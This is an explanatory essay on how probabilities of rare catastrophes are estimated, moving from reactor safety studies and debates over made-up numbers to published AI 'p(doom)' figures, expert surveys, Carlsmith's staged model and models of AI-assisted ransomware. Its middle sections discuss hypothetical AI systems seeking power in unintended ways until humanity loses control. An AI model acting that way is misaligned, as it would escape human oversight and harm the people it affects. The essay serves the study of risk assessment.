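Lewis and colleagues, who reviewed the Reactor Safety Study in 1978, thought that expert judgement could produce reliable probabilities. Their example was horse racing, where starting odds closely match results over the long run. But bettors see thousands of races and learn each result within minutes. Nobody had seen a commercial reactor melt down, so there was no comparable way to correct a bad estimate. The reviewers would still accept "credible subjective probabilities" from people with enough technical expertise. Otherwise, they advised giving a bound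 or a clearly qualified estimate.

A second problem is that people can't agree on which past cases to compare a new one with. Feynman and NASA officials, for example, disagreed about using the record of uncrewed rockets for the Shuttle. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's later blog, argues that people are right to be suspicious when a forecaster relies on a comparison class without saying so, but that they should ask for the reasoning rather than reject probability altogether.

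Readers may also mistake a guess for a measurement. One commenter on Alexander's 2013 essay pointed out that if a friend says a computer has a "fairly small chance" of breaking, people understand that the friend hasn't looked into it. If the friend says 0.05, people may assume the number came from a technical manual. Another commenter replied that people should stop making that inference. Alexander agreed that anyone who makes up a number should label it as made up. The label helps, but people often repeat a number without it.

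The best-known objection to made-up probabilities comes from *When (Not) to Use Probabilities* (2008) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI. He was responding to a conference talk about the Large Hadron Collider. The speaker had used the same figures as Ord and colleagues' illustration, at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the safety argument was wrong and at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it was. Yudkowsky thought these numbers gave shaky reasoning "an undue air of authority", though he didn't object to the reasoning that the argument might be wrong. The numbers also made it seem that one more physics paper could settle the matter, even though a critic could make the same objection to any paper.

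Yudkowsky's rule is that "numbers should come from numbers". Someone with only a gut feeling should usually keep it as a feeling, much as a fielder catches a ball without calculating where it will land. But the essay concedes a good deal:

- A number with any numerical basis at all is probably better than a vague feeling, because "humans are terrible statisticians".
- Turning feelings into numbers can expose inconsistencies, such as rating two events together as more likely than one of them alone.
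- Yudkowsky's own feelings were inconsistent. A lottery with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world seemed more alarming than the collider. Yet Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could make a million statements as safe as "The Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only once.

Yudkowsky left that inconsistency unresolved, on the grounds that changing one number to fit another makes beliefs consistent without making them more accurate.

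Alexander and Yudkowsky disagree less than their titles suggest. The doctor who half-remembers how common breast cancer is has a poor estimate of something researchers have counted, while the 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if the collider safety argument is flawed has no numerical basis. Yudkowsky also objects mainly to adopting the result of such a calculation as a final belief, which Alexander doesn't recommend either.

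### When the exact number doesn't matter

A decision often depends only on whether the probability is above or below some value. One commenter on Alexander's essay proposed that anyone who makes up numbers should work backwards to find which inputs would support each choice.

Suppose a measure would eliminate the chance of a $1 trillion loss. One shortcut, which TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* describes as often used, is to multiply the probability of a loss by its consequences. By this method, the measure is worth its cost if the probability of the loss is greater than the cost divided by $1 trillion. The break-even probability is 0.1% if the measure costs $1 billion and 2% if it costs $20 billion.

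| Estimated chance of the loss | Value of removing it | Net gain if the measure costs $1 billion | Net gain if it costs $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $5 billion | $4 billion | −$15 billion |
| 2% | $20 billion | $19 billion | 0 |
| 10% | $100 billion | $99 billion | $80 billion |

People whose estimates range from 0.5% to 10% all support the $1 billion measure, so they don't need to agree on the probability. At a cost of $20 billion, their disagreement matters, because some of their estimates are below the break-even probability of 2% and others are above it.

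The same calculation can show how much a study to settle the dispute would be worth. Suppose an official gives equal weight to 0.5% and 10%. The average is 5.25%, so the $20 billion measure has an expected gain of $32.5 billion. If a study first established which figure was right, the official would buy the measure only if it was 10%, and the expected gain would rise to $40 billion. The study is therefore worth up to $7.5 billion. If the measure cost $1 billion, the study would be worth nothing, because the official would buy the measure either way. An official who was given only the 5.25% average couldn't calculate the study's value.

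The agreement also depends on the other inputs. If the measure removed only a tenth of the risk, the break-even probability at $1 billion would rise to 1%, and people who put the probability at 0.5% would object. The calculation also treats one loss of $1 trillion as no worse than a thousand separate losses of $1 billion. A country that would struggle to recover from a single huge loss should be willing to pay more to prevent it, which lowers the break-even probability. Kaplan and Garrick point out that nobody can call a risk acceptable without looking at the alternatives. A government might prevent more harm by spending $20 billion on road safety or clean drinking water.

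### From common events to rare ones

Forecasters with a good record on elections or wars may not be good at estimating the chance of an unprecedented disaster, because accuracy on common events is little evidence of accuracy on events with a one-in-a-thousand chance.

A record of 1,000 forecasts tests a probability of 10% much better than a probability of 1 in 1,000. If a forecaster gives 1,000 events a 10% chance each and about 100 happen, that is good evidence for the forecasts, because about 200 would have happened if the true chance were 20%. If the forecaster gives another 1,000 events a 1 in 1,000 chance each and none happens, that result fits the forecasts, but it is also consistent with much lower chances. The probability of seeing no events is 37% if the true chance of each is 1 in 1,000, 90% if it is 1 in 10,000, and nearly 100% if it is one in a million.

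Overall accuracy scores give little weight to errors in small probabilities, even when those errors matter to a decision. A common one, the Brier score, squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. On average, a wrong forecast adds the square of its distance from the true probability to the score. Saying 60% when the truth is 50% adds 0.01. Saying 1% when the truth is 0.1% adds about 0.00008, less than a hundredth as much. Yet that second error would raise the estimated value of preventing a $1 trillion loss from $1 billion to $10 billion.

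Forecasting rare events also requires different knowledge. A forecaster can start an election forecast from how often governments in similar positions have won. For a disaster that has never happened, they have to judge whether some mechanism could cause it, and a good record on elections doesn't test that judgment.

People can also easily write down a probability much lower than anyone could justify. In *Stop Adding Zeroes* (Slate Star Codex, 2015), Scott Alexander criticises a writer for using figures like 10⁻⁶⁶ for how much a donation might reduce the risk of human extinction. He compares this with a chain of freak events that includes winning the Powerball lottery twice in a row and being struck by a meteorite, a tornado and a terrorist attack. That chain has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁵, which is ten times higher. Another Slate Star Codex post describes people who complained that an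 online calculator of AI risk wouldn't let them enter a probability below 0.01%. They may have been right that the risk was lower, but no forecasting record could show that they can tell 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a billion.

One commenter on the 2013 essay suggested, as a rule of thumb, distrusting any surprising conclusion that depends on a made-up probability below 1 in 10,000. The commenter thought middling guesses, such as 10%, tend not to go too badly wrong. Someone else reasonably asked what evidence supported that.

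### Deciding without a probability

People who don't trust any probability can use a decision rule that doesn't require one, such as maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Someone who follows it would pay almost $1 trillion to prevent a $1 trillion loss, even if the chance of that loss were one in a billion.

The minimax regret rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Your regret is the cost of the measure if you pay and the loss was never coming, or $1 trillion minus that cost if you don't pay and the loss comes. The second regret is larger whenever the measure costs less than $500 billion, so under this rule, you would pay anything up to that.

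| Rule | Most it justifies paying | Probability that would justify the same price |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Almost $1 trillion | Almost 100% |
| Minimax regret | $500 billion | 50% |
| Pay only if it's worthwhile across the whole range, 0.5% to 10% | $5 billion | 0.5% |
| Pay if it's worthwhile anywhere in the range | $100 billion | 10% |

So in a simple case like this, someone who follows either of the first two rules spends as much as someone who estimates that the risk is very high. The rules are most useful when precautions cost much less than the loss, but in those cases a rough probability would often lead to the same choice.

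The last two rules need a range but no best guess. They give the same answer when the measure costs less than $5 billion or more than $100 billion. Between those costs, somebody has to decide how cautious to be.

Another approach is to look for an option that does reasonably well whatever the probability is. Suppose a smaller measure costs $2 billion and prevents half the loss. If the chance of the loss is 0.5%, the smaller measure gains $0.5 billion, while the $20 billion measure loses $15 billion. If the chance is 10%, the smaller measure gains $48 billion and the $20 billion measure gains $80 billion. Choosing the smaller measure avoids a bad purchase if the chance is low, but gives up $32 billion if it is high.

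Yudkowsky suggested instead deciding about the collider by debating a general rule that would ban physics experiments whenever nobody can be absolutely certain they are safe. People would then consider more past cases and more of the rule's consequences than if they argued about one machine. This works less well for an experiment that really is more dangerous than the others, because somebody has to notice that it's an exception.

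*More LHC Philosophy, This Time with Demons* (2008) describes a stricter rule proposed by the philosopher Nicholas Shackel, that nobody should take an avoidable risk of destroying all present and future good, whatever the benefits. The rule requires no probability, but people still have to decide which risks are real enough to count. Otherwise it would forbid even trivial acts such as dropping a pencil. The rule also doesn't help when every option carries some risk of total destruction, for example if abandoning a technology would leave people exposed to a different disaster. Kaplan and Garrick made a similar point in reply to critics who opposed reactors because no list of accidents could be complete. They argued that whatever people did instead of building reactors would have unlisted dangers too.

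## What do published probabilities of an AI catastrophe rest on?

Published probabilities of an AI catastrophe rest on judgement, because there is no record of such catastrophes to count. People in the industry call such a figure a "p(doom)", short for probability of doom. The figures range from far below 1% to the 99.99% given by Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher. Some of the spread reflects real disagreement, but some arises because the figures describe different events with different deadlines.

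### What would happen, and by when?

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave one of the best-known figures in September 2025, when an interviewer asked him on stage for his p(doom). According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he disliked the term but saw a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". The quoted words include neither extinction nor a date. The two chances add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a middling future, so this looks like a rough split between good and bad outcomes.

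Other sources specified what Amodei's 25% referred to, but they differed. The headline of Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* tied the figure to job losses and security risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites the same interview for a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. Wright's *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science* (2026) reports that Amodei has also given a range of 10% to 25%.

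Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems behave as intended, wrote in a September 2026 post reproduced by TechSpot that AI "could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, adds that Hubinger considers the current risks low, so the figure is mostly about systems that don't exist yet.

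Surveys usually ask about catastrophes less severe than extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked experts about a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked 272 experts about much smaller disasters.

| Who, and when | Outcome | Deadline | Estimate | How they produced it |
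|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None | 25% | Answer to an interviewer |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | About 2036 | More than 10% | Personal judgement, posted online |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity | 2030, 2050, 2100 | 0.3%, 2%, 5% | Median of a survey |
| Four AI models, September 2026 | AI causes the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity | 2030, 2050, 2100 | 0.47%, 6%, 12.3% | Median of the models' forecasts |
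| MIT's 272 experts, late 2025 | More than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, among other criteria | 2030 | More than 10% for each of 18 kinds of AI risk | Three rounds of anonymous ratings |

An event that quickly kills everyone also kills a tenth of humanity, so extinction by a given date can't be more likely than the wider catastrophe, and a consistent forecaster should give it a lower probability. But Hubinger's figure for extinction is much higher than the surveys' figures for the wider catastrophe. If the panel's risk between 2030 and 2050 is spread evenly over those years, the panel gives about 0.8% by the autumn of 2036, and the AI models give about 2%. Hubinger's figure is at least 12 times the panel's and about five times the AI models', so the forecasts disagree even after allowing for their different dates and outcomes.

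Amodei's 25% can't be compared with the others in this way, because things could go very badly without killing a tenth of humanity, for example if AI helped a dictatorship take permanent control. The wording of the question can also change one person's answer. Someone who sees a 20% chance that humans lose control of AI, and a one-in-four chance that this would end in extinction, could honestly publish either 20% or 5%.

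A newspaper could use "catastrophe" for events of very different sizes, and the expert panel's estimates depended heavily on the size. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. In the same survey, the panel gave the 2% estimate for the death of a tenth of humanity.

### Expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute launched its panel in November 2025 with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. The panel's 2% probability by 2050 is a median, so about half the experts gave a lower figure and half a higher one. The experts also answered the same question for two specified futures.

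| Deadline | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow future, AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. These conditional figures are more useful than the 2%, because a reader who expects rapid progress can start from 5%. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before anything killed a tenth of humanity, and the percentages depend on that judgment, which is as much political as technical.

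MIT's researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts rate each risk anonymously, see how others reasoned, and revise their answers. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* says the method limits pressure to conform. But the method can't supply missing evidence. The ammonia teams sometimes agreed because they had used the same generic failure rate, and experts can likewise agree about AI because they have read the same arguments.

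Survey wording is another source of error. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its first report on the panel because of a mistake involving a question framed as a prediction of other people's judgements.

### The 2022 tournament

Before it set up the panel, the institute tried to find out whether people who disagree about these risks could persuade each other. From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half were experts, and the others were "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of forecasting world events. The tournament had four stages and offered incentives for accurate forecasts and good explanations, according to Hadshar, writing with the institute.

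Because nobody could score the answers until 2100, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. It works if the best way to guess other people's answers is to think hard about the question.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) reports forecasts of the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The median AI expert gave 3% and the median superforecaster 0.38%, about an eightfold difference. The experts differed even more among themselves, with a quarter giving 0.25% or less and another quarter giving 12% or more.

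Months of argument barely narrowed the gap. According to the tournament's report, "few minds were changed", even among the most active participants and with money offered for persuading others. Most of the ammonia teams' estimates moved closer together when the teams adopted the same assumptions about pipe lengths and hours of use, but the forecasters had no equivalent facts to agree on.

The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about the risk of an AI catastrophe. The concerned group put the risk by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%, about 170 times lower. Much of the disagreement came from differences in worldview that went well beyond AI. One side may be right, but outsiders could not tell which from the exercise.

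Some of the tournament's questions had short deadlines, and the Forecasting Research Institute announced its first accuracy results in September 2025. Even a strong link between accuracy on those questions and estimates of long-term risk would be weak evidence about which estimates are right. Predicting when AI will pass a difficult exam requires understanding the pace of progress, but not what a far more capable system would do, and Narayanan and Kapoor found the forecasters' reasoning particularly speculative on the latter. A good short-term record is therefore a much better reason to trust a forecaster on when powerful AI will arrive than on whether it will kill people.

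### Multiplying stages

In a 2021 report on power-seeking AI, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith took an approach closer to an event tree. He split one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six stages and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Stage | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans strategically and is capable enough to gain real power | 65% | 65% |
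| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's stages multiply to about 5% for a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, which need not involve extinction. Hadshar lists Carlsmith's estimate as about 14% by 2070, which matches the product of the first four stages, where the outcome is $1 trillion of damage. The same set of guesses can therefore produce two quite different headline figures. Carlsmith later raised the 5% estimate to more than 10%.

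Critics say the main problem with such calculations is the multiple-stage fallacy. If an analyst splits an event into ten stages and gives each a reasonable-sounding 80%, the product is 11%. People are reluctant to write 98% for a stage even when they should, and they find it hard to imagine that the earlier stages have happened. If AI systems had already sought power and done $1 trillion of damage, our present ideas about how well people control AI would have turned out wrong, and further failures would be more likely than they seem now. If Carlsmith's fourth stage were 80% and the fifth 60%, the result would be 9.5%, nearly double the original estimate. The product also covers only one route to catastrophe, and a full estimate would have to add the others.

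Splitting an event into stages doesn't lower its probability if the analyst gets the conditional probabilities right. An event with a 50% chance can be split into ten stages and still have a 50% chance, if each stage has about a 93% chance given the earlier ones. Splitting can also bias the estimate of catastrophe upward. Suppose safety requires five separate successes, such as a technical solution and an international agreement, and each has an 80% chance given the earlier ones. All five then succeed only 33% of the time, which makes catastrophe 67% likely. An analyst can guard against both errors by calculating the probability of catastrophe and the probability of safety, each in stages, and looking for the stage that makes the answers differ.

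I think the fallacy is a good reason to distrust the product, but a poor reason to discard the list.

 Two people who get different totals can at least see at which stage they part company.

Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* raised a different problem, that each stage's probability is itself very uncertain. It combined a range of opinions at each stage, put its best estimate for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, and concluded that the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

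As a simplified example, suppose a catastrophe requires three stages, and the true probability of each is equally likely to be 2% or 50%. There is a one in eight chance that all three are at 50%, which makes the overall risk 12.5%. Otherwise, at least one stage is at 2%, and the overall risk is 0.5% or lower. The average risk is 1.8%, and about nine-tenths of it comes from the case where all three stages are at 50%.

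Bates is right that an average can hide this pattern, but someone deciding how much to spend on prevention needs the average, because most of the expected harm lies in the unfavourable case. The method of averaging also matters. The ordinary average of 2% and 50% is 26%, while the geometric mean, which gives low figures more weight, is 10%. If each of three stages has that probability, the combined probability is 1.8% or 0.1%. Readers of the essay objected that its use of the geometric mean was overconfident.

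### Are the estimates too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore all these figures. They don't object in principle to giving a unique event a probability. Their complaint is that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways:

- **Past cases.** Insurers can count accidents among similar drivers. For AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, none of which reveals whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.
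- **A theory.** Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Nobody has a comparable model of technical progress and government.
- **The forecaster's record.** This works for elections, but a good record there says little about an event so different from anything in it.

They support the last point with a calculation. In it, one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. The second overstates a one-in-a-million risk 10,000-fold. A judge would still need about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing the first forecaster score better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, the Brier score.

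Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to work on it, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. One scoring rule imposes an infinite penalty on forecasters who give 0% to something that then happens, which encourages those who are unsure to report a higher figure. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that there are also reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, but leave them aside because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want restrictions.

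That last step is the weakest. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can know that a restriction would raise it. Who bears the burden of proof is also a political choice, and nuclear regulators place it on the company that wants to build the reactor.

Defenders of forecasting also argue that people who state probabilities commit themselves to how they would react to future events. If someone puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a million and the chance of a major AI-enabled blackout at 1%, the probability of both can't exceed one in a million. Dividing that by 1% shows that, after such a blackout, they can't consistently put the risk of catastrophe above 1 in 10,000. Someone who starts with a 10% risk and an 80% chance of a blackout can't go above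 12.5%. The two people disagree about the blackout, which others can observe, as well as about the catastrophe. Whether the blackout happens therefore provides some evidence relevant to their dispute, though it doesn't validate either long-term figure.

A forecast of AI catastrophe has to assume some amount of safety work, and most published figures don't state how much. An astronomer can calculate the risk from an asteroid if nobody acts, and a government can then compare that risk with the cost of a defence. AI has no such baseline, because people build it, and companies try to make it controllable as part of making a usable product. If the expert panel's 2% assumes that governments will respond to warnings, nobody can use it to argue that governments don't need to respond.

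### What AI forecasters add

In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of forecasting ability. Two months later the institute launched a dashboard on which four AI models estimate catastrophic risks. On 10 September their median probability of an AI catastrophe was 0.01% within twelve months, 0.47% by 2030 and 6% by 2050.

AI models' match with superforecasters is evidence of skill at weighing news and past frequencies on questions that can later be checked. The models are also useful because they can answer the same question in the same wording every week and give hundreds of conditional forecasts. When each model assumed that AI capabilities six months later would be at the high end of its own forecasts, its probability of catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 on the institute's combined measure.

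But the match doesn't show that the 6% is accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor's second forecaster, who never goes below 1%, could have passed the same test. The models' estimates for 2050 differ fivefold, from 1.5% for Anthropic's Opus 5 to 7.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. What happens by 2050 is unlikely to show which estimate is closer. Someone who gives the two equal weight now should still give the higher one a weight of 48% if no catastrophe has happened by then.

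Taking the median of four models gives less protection against error than it might seem to, because the models can share the same faults. Two come from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, and all four have probably learned from much the same text, including earlier human estimates of this risk. The median is also sensitive to which models the institute includes. For it to be 6%, the three models other than Opus 5 must all have given roughly 4.5% or more. If one of the two middle models had agreed with Opus 5, the median would have been between about 3% and 4.5%.

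The second digit of 0.47% therefore means very little. By the standard applied to reactor figures, 0.47% is more spurious than Hubinger's "more than 10%", which is stated only as a rough figure.

### The dispute of September 2026

Hubinger's figure reached an unusually large audience. Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, had accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Hubinger replied in support, gave the estimate, and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for keeping superintelligent AI aligned with human intentions. Many people took the reply for a blunder or marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public.

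Gold (2026) objected in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that when a senior scientist says "10%", the public takes it as an expert's measurement, although no data, model or observations support it. Shendruk (2026) called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" in *Stop trusting the extinction math* and argued that averaging many hunches only produces another hunch. That argument is partly right, because averaging removes errors that differ from person to person but leaves the errors that everyone shares. Benthall (2026) complained in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* that "AI" is too vague to count as a hazard, and asked what outcome could be similarly bad to extinction. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) mocked the habit of making up a number to avoid keeping track of a complicated subject.

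The critics had a good case that readers would misunderstand the figure. Shendruk's own article gives Hubinger's deadline as 2030 instead of about 2036, which more than doubles the implied risk per year. Axios suggests that people inside an AI company can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while outsiders hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety giving one-in-ten odds of disaster. But uncertainty alone doesn't lead to 10%, since someone with no idea of the risk could as easily say 1% or 50%.

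Hubinger, however, had presented the figure as an opinion, writing "I personally think". Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning pioneer of the field, puts the risk at 10% to 20%, but Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, quotes him as saying that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

Gold wanted researchers to warn people without numbers, and the prominent researcher Paul Christiano did so that same week. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Christiano, who was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team, warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term. Readers won't mistake that phrase for a measurement, but they can't tell from it whether he agrees with Hubinger.

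Low estimates need support as well. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, calls any p(doom) a wild guess but also considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, a comparison with no more data behind it than Hubinger's figure. The mathematician Timothy Gowers takes a position between the two camps in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026). He joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute without knowing how worried to be, because the stakes seemed high enough to justify more people thinking about the problem. He notes that cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation. One can make that argument without an exact p(doom), but only with some reason to believe that the work would reduce the risk by that much.

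Hubinger's probability drew most of the attention, but his statement that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence was better supported. As head of the relevant research team, he was in a position to know, and outsiders can ask the company for a plan and judge any it produces.

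## Can AI risk be modelled step by step, as reactor accidents are?

Carlsmith multiplied six guesses about events that nobody has seen. An analysis of AI misuse can use better evidence, because criminals already break into computer systems, and security companies, police and insurers have counted some of the results. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) use such records to adapt reactor-style analysis to AI. They work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management.

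They want to improve on the usual practice of AI companies, which test whether an AI model has a dangerous ability and add safeguards if it does. Such a test doesn't estimate how much harm the ability would cause, or how much of that harm the safeguards would prevent. The method of Murray and colleagues has six steps:

1. **Choose scenarios.** Each combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack. The categories they suggest for cyberattacks allow 560 combinations, so analysts keep the common and plausible ones.
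2. **Break each scenario into values.** These are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each necessary step, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. **Set a baseline.** The analysts estimate every value for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help.
4. **Match each value to a test of AI ability.** They mostly use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with scores.
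5. **Ask experts how AI would change each value.** The experts suppose that attackers have an AI model able to solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. They give a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies in between.
6. **Simulate.** A computer draws one number for each value from the experts' ranges, multiplies them, and repeats this many thousands of times. This procedure, called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a spread of possible yearly losses.

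A reactor analyst would be familiar with most of these steps, but not step 5. Analysts can estimate how often a pump fails by counting failures of similar pumps, but nobody has measured how much damage follows when an AI model solves a harder puzzle.

The analysts also have to decide how finely to divide an attack. Experts can estimate a narrow step more easily than a whole attack, but when judging the whole attack they may allow for routes the analysts didn't list. For simplicity, Murray and colleagues give unlisted routes a probability of zero. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study worried about the same omission.

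### A ransomware scenario

A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In one, gangs of about ten people attack firms with 75 to 250 employees using ransomware, software that locks a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment.

| Baseline value, without AI | Low | Best estimate | High |
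|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs making this kind of attack | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | – | 6.4% | – |
| Average ransom per successful attack | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Victim's cost of recovery | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

The best estimates give 2,000 attempts and 128 successful attacks a year. At about $0.8 million each, they cost $102 million.

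Some of these inputs are counts, but others are chains of guesses. To get the figure of ten gangs, the analysts assumed that about 700 groups and individuals carry out ransomware attacks. They multiplied this by the share that are gangs of the right size, the share of those that pick firms of this size, and so on. The shares came from different reports, and by multiplying them the analysts assumed that they don't depend on each other.

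The analysts reached 200 attempts by weighing three estimates: 150 from a gang's working hours, 350 from past successes, and 400 from the income a gang needs to stay together. For the second estimate, they assumed that a tenth of attempts succeed. If they had used their own success rate of 6.4%, it would have been about 550, above the top of their range. An error in the success rate therefore also affects the estimated number of attempts, though the calculation treats the two as separate inputs.

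The baseline passes a rough check. When the analysts scaled these gangs' income up to all ransomware criminals, they got about $600 million a year, compared with the $813 million in ransom payments that one company counted for 2024. Few AI risk estimates can be checked against anything so concrete. But the scaling relies on the same guess about the number of criminals, and ransoms make up only a fifth of the estimated damage.

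The next step was to add AI. The analysts asked nine human experts about this scenario, and also had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five imaginary experts. The simulated experts' answers gave these yearly losses:

| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most frequent result | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best of autumn 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
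| Able to solve every task in the tests | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

In the first row, the high figure is about 200 times the low one. The human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. A few extreme outcomes pulled their average above the middle half of the simulated results.

The $102 million baseline is a product of best estimates, whereas the $103 million in the table is the most frequent result of a simulation, so the small difference between them doesn't show that AI adds almost nothing. When a few very high results stretch a distribution, its most frequent value can be far below its average. The simulation's most frequent success rate with AI was only 1.6%, lower than the 6.4% baseline, although the average success rate rose.

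Averages can mislead too. In two of the nine scenarios, the estimated loss fell when attackers had the AI of autumn 2025. Murray and colleagues attribute this to the simulated experts' answers, which allowed that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers and had narrower ranges than the baseline. Suppose a baseline value has a nine in ten chance of being 10 and a one in ten chance of being 100, so its average is 19. If a simulated expert's range is narrow and centred on 10, the average falls to about 10, even though the most likely value hasn't changed.

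The analysts advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They published them so that other experts could say which inputs they disagree with.

### From puzzle scores to damage

The estimates with AI depend on two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that people were rewarded for finding. Neither tests how well an AI model can deceive an employee or negotiate a ransom. The analysts linked ransom payments to Cybench because some of its puzzles involve encryption, but they conceded that the size of a ransom probably has little to do with either benchmark.

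The experts therefore had to answer odd questions, such as how many gangs would exist if AI could solve a particular task. Their answers varied much more for quantities, such as the number of gangs, than for the chance of success at a step, and the variation in quantities grew as the tasks became harder. One expert gave a figure a third of the baseline, apparently having overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty.

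*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a workshop on these methods. The 22 experts broadly agreed that benchmarks can show that an ability exists but not how likely people are to use it or how much harm would follow. The paper describes expert elicitation as partly a way to make up for tests that don't measure what a risk analysis needs. Experts can add knowledge that the tests lack, but the estimate then rests mainly on their judgement, as many p(doom) figures do.

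The method also assigns the same risk to any two AI models that can solve every benchmark task, even if one is far more capable than the other.

### Networks, bands and underwriters

To avoid some of these problems, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different form of analysis, which uses Bayesian networks to judge whether a threat has crossed a risk threshold. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain facts, with arrows showing which facts affect which others. Evidence about one fact lets the analyst update the probabilities of the rest.

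Suppose an analyst starts by estimating a 10% chance that a new AI model would greatly help ransomware gangs. A test flags 80% of the models that would help and 20% of those that wouldn't. If the test flags the new model, the chance rises to 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.18), or 31%. A rule requiring action above 25% would now apply.

If a second test with the same accuracy also flags the model, the chance rises to 64%, provided the tests make independent errors. If both tests use nearly the same puzzles, the chance should stay near 31%, because the second result adds almost no information. A network can represent this overlap, but somebody still has to estimate its size.

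The network can also include defences, which the nine cyber scenarios hold fixed while attackers get better tools. But the number of probabilities it needs grows quickly. A yes-or-no fact with ten yes-or-no causes can need 1,024, one for each combination of causes. A standard network also can't contain loops, such as attackers changing their methods in response to defenders, who then change theirs.

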